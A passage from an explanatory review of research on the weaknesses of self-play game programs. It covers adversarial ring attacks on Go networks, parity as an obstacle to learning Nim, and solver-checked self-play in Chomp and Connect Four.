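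The program fails even where distances are short. Tseng and colleagues built an 11×11 position that contains a closed ring and that Black should win. At 512 visits, the program gave White a 79.9 per cent chance of winning. When they swapped one stone to break the ring, it correctly gave White 1.7 per cent. At 2,048 visits, it evaluated the closed ring correctly too. Any two patches on this board can exchange information in a single layer, so limited reach can't explain the error.

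To check whether the new attack worked only on transformers, Tseng and colleagues trained a ten-block convolutional network with similar self-play settings. The adversary trained against the transformer also beat the convolutional network, without further training. But the convolutional network became vulnerable to the original adversary at a lower playing strength than the transformer did, which they took as a sign that transformers may be slightly more robust.

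### Do the two results conflict?

The studies measured different things.

| Network | Training games | Starting position | Adversary trained against | Adversary's wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, June 2022 (convolution) | Self-play | Empty board | This network | 97% at 4,096 visits |
| Vision transformer | Self-play | Empty board | KataGo, then this network | 78% at 65,536 visits |
| Ten-block convolutional network | Human | Ring on the board | KataGo | 70.4% |
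| ResTNet | Human | Ring on the board | KataGo | 23.9% |

Ju and colleagues show that attention reduces losses to a fixed attack, but Tseng and colleagues show that it does not stop an attacker who adapts. It probably would not stop one against ResTNet either, since ResTNet still lost almost a quarter of its games to an adversary that had never trained against it.

The transformer program's 2.5 per cent loss rate is weak evidence that attention helps, because the same adversary also won only a few per cent of its games against Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo, which are both convolutional, though they used far more search. Most of the drop from KataGo's 97 per cent probably comes from the adversary facing an unfamiliar opponent. Ju and colleagues' comparison avoids this problem because the adversary was equally unfamiliar with both networks.

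Differences between the two designs may also matter. ResTNet has a token for each point and uses convolution to process local patterns. The vision transformer puts four points into each token, which may make a single liberty harder to track. It also learned Go less efficiently in general. The ten-block convolutional network, with a fifth as many parameters, ended up slightly stronger than the eight-layer transformer. Tseng and colleagues leave open the possibility that a much deeper transformer, or another design, would handle rings correctly.

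The missing experiment would train one adversary against ResTNet and another against its convolutional counterpart, with the same amount of computation for each. If the attack on ResTNet took much longer to find, attention would be a real defence. If the adversaries learned to beat both networks equally quickly, the 24 openings would mostly have measured how well one attack transfers to a different network.

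### Why a direct link may not be enough

Attention gives each stone direct access to information from any other point, but the network still has to trace stones from neighbour to neighbour to identify which ones belong to the same string. It could do this in fewer layers than convolution. Once every stone has information about connected stones two steps away, the next layer can extend this to four steps, and the one after that to eight, so tracing a string of 16 stones might take four or five layers instead of fifteen. But training will produce this method only if cruder ones fail often enough.

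Cruder methods may almost never fail in ordinary games. Wu suspects that networks count a ring's liberties more than once. A comment on *Inside the mind of a superhuman Go model* argues that counting eyes twice would be even more harmful. If a partial count of eyes travels around a ring in the same way, the network can count one eye as two. In the training games, groups with two or more eyes nearly always live, whatever surrounds them, so the network learns to treat such groups as completely safe. Having many liberties is weaker evidence of safety, because a surrounded group with many liberties can still die.

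This explanation doesn't depend on convolution, since an attention network that adds up eyes over several layers could make the same mistake. The explanation would also account for why the 11×11 program's evaluation changed so completely when one stone broke the ring. Nobody has confirmed that either kind of network counts eyes this way.

### Is self-play the cause?

Tseng and colleagues found the same weakness in networks without convolutional blocks. They suggest that self-play training is a likely remaining cause, because both players have the same blind spots.

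One of the transformer program's games against professionals supports this. The program lost to Ryan Li, a 4-dan professional, after misplaying the Flying Dagger, a notoriously complicated opening sequence. Early versions of KataGo had the same weakness until Wu added positions from the sequence to the training games. Tseng and colleagues did not have those positions, and their program developed the same weakness with a completely different network. The sequence is played in one corner, so distance does not explain why self-play failed to teach it.

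However, the ten-block network in Ju and colleagues' study never trained by self-play, and it still lost 70 per cent of its games from ring positions, so the weakness can arise without self-play. Large rings are also rare in human games. A lack of rings in the training games therefore fits both cases better than anything peculiar to self-play.

Missing examples don't fully explain the losses either. KataGo's later networks trained on many rings and still lost to new shapes. Of the two networks that learned from the same human games, one lost three times as often as the other, so the architecture affects how much a network learns from the same examples. Tseng and colleagues' result rules out convolution as the only cause, but convolution may still make the problem worse.

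Ju and colleagues expect self-play to make ResTNet more robust than training on human games did, but the evidence so far suggests otherwise. Tseng and colleagues tested successive versions of their transformer program and found that it became vulnerable early in training and showed no sign of recovering. Training ResTNet and its convolutional counterpart by self-play on the full 19×19 board would show whether self-play helps, though it would take far more compute than the 9×9 experiments.

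### KataGo's transformers

Until recently, the main argument against attention in game programs was that it required too much computation. Even in September 2026, *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* kept convolution for its final program, although the best attention network predicted moves and results slightly better. Attention ran more slowly and used more memory. The convolutional network was not purely local, because it also had pooling in every second block.

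KataGo has moved towards attention. Its May release, *Bunch of bugfixes yay, and better Metal for MacOS* (2026), included experimental support for training transformers, although the playing program could not yet run them. Transformer networks followed later in the year. *Transformers are here*, a notice from AI Sensei, a commercial service that analyses players' games, reports that the strongest of them gives significantly better analysis than its predecessor with the same number of playouts and at about the same speed.

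AI Sensei also reports fewer misreads in complicated fights, but gives no figures and does not mention rings or ladders. If the new networks still receive KataGo's ladder features, their ladder play will show little about the effect of attention. Rings would be a better test. Researchers could train KataGo's convolutional and transformer networks on the same self-play games, including the ring positions that Wu added, and then train an adversary against each. This would separate the effect of attention from that of the training games, at a much higher level of play than either study reached.

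## Games with known perfect play: Nim, Chomp and Connect Four

For most Go positions, nobody knows the best move, so researchers have had to judge Go networks using stronger programs, constructed positions and lost games. In a solved game, researchers can mark every move right or wrong, including moves in games that the program won only because its opponent also made mistakes.

Nim, Chomp and Connect Four all have exact solvers. Nim and Chomp are impartial games, meaning both players always have the same moves available. Nim is also an extreme case of long-range dependency, because the right move depends on all the heaps together, even though a position has no geometry and therefore no distances.

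### Nim and the exclusive-or

A Nim position consists of heaps of counters. The players take turns removing one or more counters from a single heap, and whoever takes the last counter wins. The mathematician Charles Bouton published a complete strategy in 1901. Its first step is to write the size of each heap in binary, so heaps of 3, 4 and 5 become 011, 100 and 101.

| Heap | Fours | Twos | Ones |
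|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Exclusive-or: 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The bottom row has a 1 under each column that contains an odd number of 1s. This operation is called exclusive-or, and its result over all the heaps is the nim-sum, which is 2 here. The player to move loses against perfect play exactly when the nim-sum is 0. Every move changes one heap, so it always makes a nim-sum of 0 nonzero, while at least one move from any nonzero nim-sum makes it 0. A player who always leaves a nim-sum of 0 will eventually empty the board by taking the last counter.

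To leave a nim-sum of 0, a player has to replace one heap with the exclusive-or of that heap and the current nim-sum. In the example, the 3 would become 1, the 4 would become 6 or the 5 would become 7. Heaps can only shrink, so the only winning move takes two counters from the heap of 3. Changing any one heap can change the winning move or eliminate it. If the 5 were a 4, the only winning move would take the whole heap of 3. If it were a 7, there would be no winning move. If instead the 4 were a 3, the winning move would take the whole heap of 5.

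### Why part of the board gives no hint

The parity of a list of bits is whether it contains an odd or even number of 1s. Each column of the nim-sum is a parity calculation, so flipping any one bit in a column flips that column's result.

Suppose a player can see every Nim heap except one, no heap holds more than seven counters, and the hidden heap is equally likely to hold any number from 0 to 7. Exactly one of those eight sizes makes the nim-sum 0, so the player to move has a one in eight chance of being in a losing position, whatever the visible heaps contain. In Go, by contrast, someone who sees nine tenths of the board can usually make a good guess at who is ahead.

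Zhou and Riis (2022), in *Impartial Games*, argue that parity makes Nim hard for a neural network. Networks learn gradually, by strengthening features that agree with the right answer slightly more often than chance. In a parity problem, a feature that covers only some of the bits agrees with the answer no more often than chance, so partial progress doesn't improve the network's results.

### Self-play with five, six and seven heaps

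Zhou and Riis trained an AlphaZero-style program on three starting positions. Its network was an LSTM, a recurrent design that reads its input one item at a time and keeps a running memory. They compared its outputs with the correct answers given by the nim-sum. The last column of the table is calculated by counting the positions with a nim-sum of 0.

| Starting heaps | Legal positions | Simulations per move | Value output correct | Correct if the answer is always "win" |
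|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 3, 5, 7, 9 | 3,840 | 50 | 90% | 90.0% |
| The same plus 11 | 46,080 | 60 | Over 60% | 92.5% |
| The same plus 11 and 13 | 645,120 | 100 | About 50% | 93.6% |

The policy also got worse as the number of heaps grew. With five heaps, its preferred move was correct far more often than a random move, but with seven it was barely better than random. The program's rating against its own earlier versions rose quickly with five heaps and more slowly with six. With seven, it stopped rising after about 420 rounds of training.

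Zhou and Riis compare the value output with a coin toss, but calling every position a win, as in the last column, is a harder baseline to beat. Only 384 of the 3,840 five-heap positions are losing, so this baseline would also get 90 per cent. With seven heaps, the network did far worse than the baseline, assuming the 10,000 test positions were sampled evenly from all legal ones. A failure to learn parity can't fully explain this, because a network trained on correct results would still have learned that most positions are wins. This network learned from the results of its own games, in which both players often missed the winning move, so the player with a won position frequently lost.

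The network had learned to play only some positions well. With five heaps, the winning first move takes all nine counters from the largest heap, and the policy gave that move a probability of 97.9 per cent. If the heap of 7 is reduced to 5, the winning move takes seven counters from the largest heap, but the policy gave 97.4 per cent to taking eight, which loses. Search did not correct the mistake, visiting the winning move only about nine times in more than four million simulations. In the seven-heap starting position, the policy gave nearly equal probability to every move and the value output was close to 0 everywhere. After the same amount of search, two of the winning moves had each received only about 1 per cent of the visits.

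### Champions and experts

Zhou and Riis distinguish two levels of skill to describe this pattern. A champion gets the best possible result from the starting position against any opponent, if necessary by steering the game towards positions it knows. An expert finds the best move in every legal position.

Their clearest example is a board with one heap of 2 and 100 heaps of 1. The first player wins by taking both counters from the heap of 2. Every remaining heap then holds a single counter, so neither player has a choice that matters and the first player takes the last one. A program can become a champion on this board by memorising one move. An expert must also handle positions in which the heap of 2 remains and any number of the other heaps are gone, which requires working out whether the number of single-counter heaps left, up to 100, is odd or even.

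Self-play rewards winning from the starting position, so it trains programs to do that rather than to play well from any position. Programs trained this way can still lose from the starting position. The Go program KataGo is far stronger than people in ordinary games, but an opponent can beat it by setting up a ring-shaped group.

### Why learning stalls

Zhou and Riis trace the failure to the AlphaZero training loop. When the policy is no better than random, search doesn't concentrate on good moves. The games then end more or less at random, so the value output learns very little from their results, and the next round of searches is no better. Zhou and Riis cite their own earlier experiments, in which a network learning parity did no better than guessing when a modest share of its labels were wrong.

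They ran two control experiments with five heaps. In the first, they replaced the network with lookup tables with a separate entry for every position and kept the rest of the training the same. The tables reached about 80 per cent accuracy, roughly twice the network's score for the policy. A lookup table can't generalise from one position to another, so it can do well only if self-play visits most of the positions. The five-heap games therefore covered enough positions, and the network was limiting the accuracy.

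The second control removed parity from the game. Each player could take counters only from certain heaps, so the best strategy was to take one counter at a time to avoid running out of moves. The network learned this within ten rounds. Zhou and Riis take the contrast as evidence that parity is the obstacle, but the new game is also easier because taking one counter is right in every position, so choosing a move requires little information about the board.

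The study later appeared in the journal *Machine Learning*, according to Queen Mary University of London's *Søren Riis and Bei Zhou show AI's game-playing still has flaws* (2026). Riis and Zhou acknowledge that they tried only one kind of network and left out several improvements to AlphaZero. A network whose output doesn't depend on the order of the heaps would suit Nim better.

### Giving the network the previous position

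Nim is much easier for a player who remembers the last position. Suppose the heaps were 3, 5 and 6, which have a nim-sum of 0, and the opponent has just reduced the 5 to 4. The new nim-sum is the exclusive-or of 5 and 4, which is 1. The player therefore needs a heap that gets smaller when combined with 1 by exclusive-or. Only the 3 does, becoming 2. This leaves heaps of 2, 4 and 6, which again have a nim-sum of 0. The player found the new nim-sum from the old and new sizes of one heap, without combining all the heaps.

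Riis (2024), in *Overcoming a Learning Bottleneck in Impartial Games*, develops this idea into a proposal for network design. Riis first proves that a restricted type of network with a fixed number of layers can't play every Nim position correctly once the board is large enough. In this type, each unit switches on after a fixed number of suitable inputs, however many inputs there are, a restriction that ordinary networks don't have. But the restricted type can work out the reply from two successive positions if the earlier one had a nim-sum of 0.

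That condition matters because copying the size of the opponent's change only preserves the old nim-sum. A player who starts from a bad position will keep returning to one, and must find the first winning move by some other method.

Riis tested the idea on boards with 20 heaps of up to 15 counters. The network had two hidden layers of 256 units and learned from examples with correct answers, not from self-play. Each example contained a position with a nim-sum of 0, a random move from it, and all the winning replies. Riis used 80 per cent of the million examples for training.

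A network that saw only the current position chose a winning move in about 8 per cent of the test positions. These positions have about 150 legal moves, and roughly ten of them win, so a random legal move would do almost as well. A network that also saw the previous position reached 54 per cent after 23 passes through the data, 88 per cent after 45 and over 99.99 per cent by the end of training. When it was at 54 per cent, nearly all of its errors had only the lowest binary digit wrong.

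This is one training run with one random seed, and every example satisfied the condition on the earlier position. The original version of the paper, *Mastering NIM and Impartial Games with Weak Neural Networks* (2024), said that recent history would let limited AlphaZero models play Nim perfectly "in principle". Riis leaves open whether self-play would discover the method.

Riis also points out that a recurrent network could read the heaps one at a time and keep a running nim-sum, with a simple update for each heap. Zhou and Riis had used a recurrent network, so the network's general design probably allowed a solution that training did not find.

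### Chomp and Grundy numbers

Chomp starts with a rectangle of squares. A player chooses a square and removes it, along with every square that is neither above it nor to its left. The top left square is poisoned, and the player who takes it loses.

Grundy numbers extend the nim-sum to games like Chomp. The Grundy number of a position is the smallest non-negative integer that is not the Grundy number of any position one move away. A position with no moves therefore has Grundy number 0, and a Nim heap of n counters has Grundy number n. The player to move is in a losing position exactly when its Grundy number is 0. In Chomp, this calculation excludes taking the poisoned square, because that move loses at once.

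In Chomp, a single row of n squares has Grundy number n − 1, because it works like a Nim heap of the n − 1 safe squares. An L-shape made of the top row and left column works like two Nim heaps, one for each arm, so its Grundy number is the exclusive-or of their lengths. From a full 2×2 board, the possible moves leave:

- an L with two arms of one square, which has Grundy number 0;
- a row of two squares, with Grundy number 1;
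- a column of two squares, also with Grundy number 1.

The smallest missing number is 2, so the first player wins, by leaving the L.

The same strategy wins on every larger square board. The first player takes the square diagonally next to the poisoned one, which leaves an L with equal arms, and then copies each of the opponent's moves on the other arm.

On other rectangles the first player can also force a win. If taking only the bottom right corner were a losing move, the opponent would have a winning reply. That reply would also remove the corner, so the first player could have opened with it. This argument doesn't identify the winning move, and nobody knows a general formula for it, so a solver has to compute Grundy numbers position by position. On a board with 9 rows and 10 columns, two of the 90 first moves win. On a board with 10 rows and 11 columns, only one of the 110 first moves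 wins, and it removes 72 squares.

### Self-play marked by a solver

In *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games*, Kong, Ram and Yu (2026) trained AlphaZero-style programs on Chomp and Connect Four and checked their moves with exact solvers. On the standard 6×7 Connect Four board, the first player can force a win by starting in the middle column.

For each game and board size, the researchers trained three networks from different random starting weights. They graded 60 complete self-play games and a smaller set of positions reached by random moves. In Chomp, they counted only positions that have a winning move. Besides ordinary self-play, they tried giving the Chomp networks the last three positions as input, as Riis's work suggests, and adding the solver's answers to the training.

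| Game | Training | Correct moves in its own games | Correct moves in random positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chomp, 9×10 | Self-play | 60.9% of 800 | 50.0% of 34 |
| Chomp, 9×10 | Self-play with past positions | 48.3% of 563 | 17.6% of 34 |
| Chomp, 9×10 | Self-play with solver labels | 94.8% of 1,123 | 100% of 34 |
| Chomp, 10×11 | Self-play | 47.4% of 1,021 | 40.0% of 35 |
| Chomp, 10×11 | Self-play with past positions | 46.3% of 685 | 28.6% of 35 |
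| Chomp, 10×11 | Self-play with solver labels | 100% of 793 | 82.9% of 35 |
| Connect Four | Self-play | 78.5% of 2,165 | 58.9% of 56 |
| Connect Four | Self-play with solver labels | 84.9% of 2,153 | 76.8% of 56 |

Programs trained by ordinary self-play made at least one mistake in every game. In Chomp, their first move was wrong in all 120 games. They played much better near the end, when few squares remained and the winning move was easy to find, so the overall percentages probably overstate how well they handled full boards.

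The Connect Four figures are strict in a different way, because the solver chooses the fastest win or the slowest loss. A move that wins more slowly than necessary therefore counts as a mistake.

The program played one game against itself on each of the square 9×9 and 10×10 boards and found the winning move every time. In both games the first player took the diagonal square and then copied the opponent. The opponent only removed the last square of an arm, so the games did not test whether the program could copy a larger cut. Kong and colleagues present the square boards as a check that their software worked, and the results are weak evidence that the network had learned anything about Chomp in general.

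Past positions did not help, and on the 9×10 board they seem to have made play worse. Kong and colleagues point out that a Nim move changes one heap, but a Chomp move can remove a large block and change many later possibilities, so comparing two positions doesn't reveal a simple reply. Riis's method also requires the earlier position to be lost for the player to move, and a program that opens every game with a mistake doesn't leave its opponent in such a position with its first move.

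### What solver labels changed

Kong and colleagues added the solver's answers as a third term in the training loss, which pulled the policy towards the winning moves in positions from the program's own games. They kept the same network design, amount of search and number of games. On the 10×11 board, this change raised the share of correct moves from 47.4 to 100 per cent, and all 60 games were perfect.

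A convolutional network of this size can therefore learn to play perfect games on this board from 7,000 training games, if someone tells it which moves win. The ordinary program is thus unlikely to have failed because its network was too small or the wrong type. Its training targets are a more likely cause. The researchers found that in Connect Four, players went on to win from 14.4 per cent of the positions that were lost according to the solver, and each of those wins would give the network a wrong label. For ordinary self-play in Chomp, the figure was only 3 to 4 per cent, but it excludes won positions that the player went on to lose, which may be the more common error when a program misses about half of its winning moves.

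In Zhou and Riis's terms, the labelled 10×11 program was a champion in these games but not an expert, because it still chose a wrong move in 6 of the 35 random positions. The labels covered only positions from its own games, and a program that always finds the winning moves never reaches the positions that follow its own mistakes.

The random samples are too small for precise comparisons. A score of 29 out of 35 is compatible with a true rate from about 67 to 92 per cent, and even 34 out of 34 could come from a program that is right 90 per cent of the time. In Chomp, the gap between the ordinary program's own games and random positions could be due to chance. The drop in Connect Four, from 78.5 to 58.9 per cent, is probably too large to be due to chance, but part of it may arise because complete games include many easy late moves, with only one or two columns open.

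The training runs were also short. Each Chomp network learned from 7,000 games and each Connect Four network from 14,000, whereas AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million. The researchers tested only the final version of each network. Larger and longer runs can do better at Connect Four. In another study, the largest networks came close to perfect play. The results therefore show what the networks didn't learn from a small amount of self-play, but they don't establish a limit on the method.

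### Positions that self-play rarely visits

*AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (Neumann and Gros, 2024) counted how often each position occurred in AlphaZero's training games and ranked the positions from most to least common. The counts followed Zipf's law, a pattern best known from word frequencies, in which frequency is proportional to 1/rank^α. In Connect Four and Pentago, another game where players try to line up pieces, α was between about 0.8 and 1. When α is 1, the thousandth most common position occurs a thousandth as often as the most common one.

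The pattern comes mainly from how games branch. Every game starts from the same position, some share the next few moves, and most later positions occur in very few games. Random play produces a similar curve, so better play doesn't remove it.

Neumann and Gros then checked the networks' value outputs against a Connect Four solver. The error grew steadily as positions became rarer, even though rarer positions come later in the game and take the solver much less time. The networks were most accurate on positions that are slow to solve but common in training. This is good evidence that a position's frequency in training affects accuracy, but a position that a solver can finish quickly may still be hard for a network to judge without search.

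Many games of checkers and Oware, a seed-sowing game, lead to the same few endings, so some late positions are unusually common. The largest networks became more accurate on these endings but less accurate on more important early positions, and they played worse overall than smaller networks.

If rare positions are the problem, starting games from them should help. Trudeau and Bowling (2023) tested this with the program Go-Exploit in *Targeted Search Control in AlphaZero for Effective Policy Improvement*. Ordinary AlphaZero starts every game from the opening position and varies its moves only at the beginning. Go-Exploit starts many of its games from positions saved from earlier games or searches. It needs no solver or human knowledge.

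Trudeau and Bowling trained each version 30 times. At the end of training, the four versions of Go-Exploit scored between 59 and 64 per cent against ordinary AlphaZero in Connect Four, and between 64 and 67 per cent in 9×9 Go. Go-Exploit trained on many more different positions deep in the game. It also predicted the results of ordinary games from the opening more accurately, with a mean squared error of 0.15 to 0.17 in Connect Four, compared with 0.20 for AlphaZero.

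Go-Exploit may have benefited from shorter games as well as wider coverage. Because its games started in the middle, it finished about twice as many in the same amount of training and had about twice as many independent results to learn from. Trudeau and Bowling measured strength against other programs rather than the share of perfect moves, so their results don't show whether Go-Exploit would fix the errors that solvers reveal.

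### A hard function or missing positions?

The strongest evidence that the function itself is hard to learn comes from Nim. In Riis's test with 20 heaps, the network was trained on correct answers, and its training and test positions came from the same source. It still did little better than random moves when it saw only the current position, and neither missing positions nor bad self-play results can explain this. The lookup tables for five heaps also suggest that the function is hard to learn. Neither experiment rules out success with a different network or more training.

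Parity explains much less about Connect Four, where seeing most of the board usually gives a hint of who is winning. Self-play Connect Four programs make more errors on rare positions, and they improve when their games start from more varied positions. Chomp falls between Nim and Connect Four. Its Grundy numbers follow no known formula, but training on solver labels was enough to produce perfect games on one board, so those winning moves were learnable.

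Adding solver labels doesn't cleanly show whether errors come from poor coverage of positions or from a function that is hard to learn, because a program that learns better moves also starts visiting different positions. A fuller experiment would train four versions of the same Chomp program, with or without solver labels and starting games from either the full board or random positions. If random starts helped without labels, coverage would be a large part of the problem. If labels on random positions still left many errors, the function would be hard for the network to learn. Kong and colleagues could have started by comparing their programs with Go-Exploit, but they did not.

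Parity can arise in chess too, though it seldom decides a game. Zhou and Riis set up a chess position in which the pawn moves work like a small game of Nim. Leela Chess Zero's policy assigned a probability of 50.4 per cent to a losing pawn move and 20.7 per cent to the winning one. But its value output for the position after the winning move was 90 per cent, and search selected that move after evaluating only a few positions.
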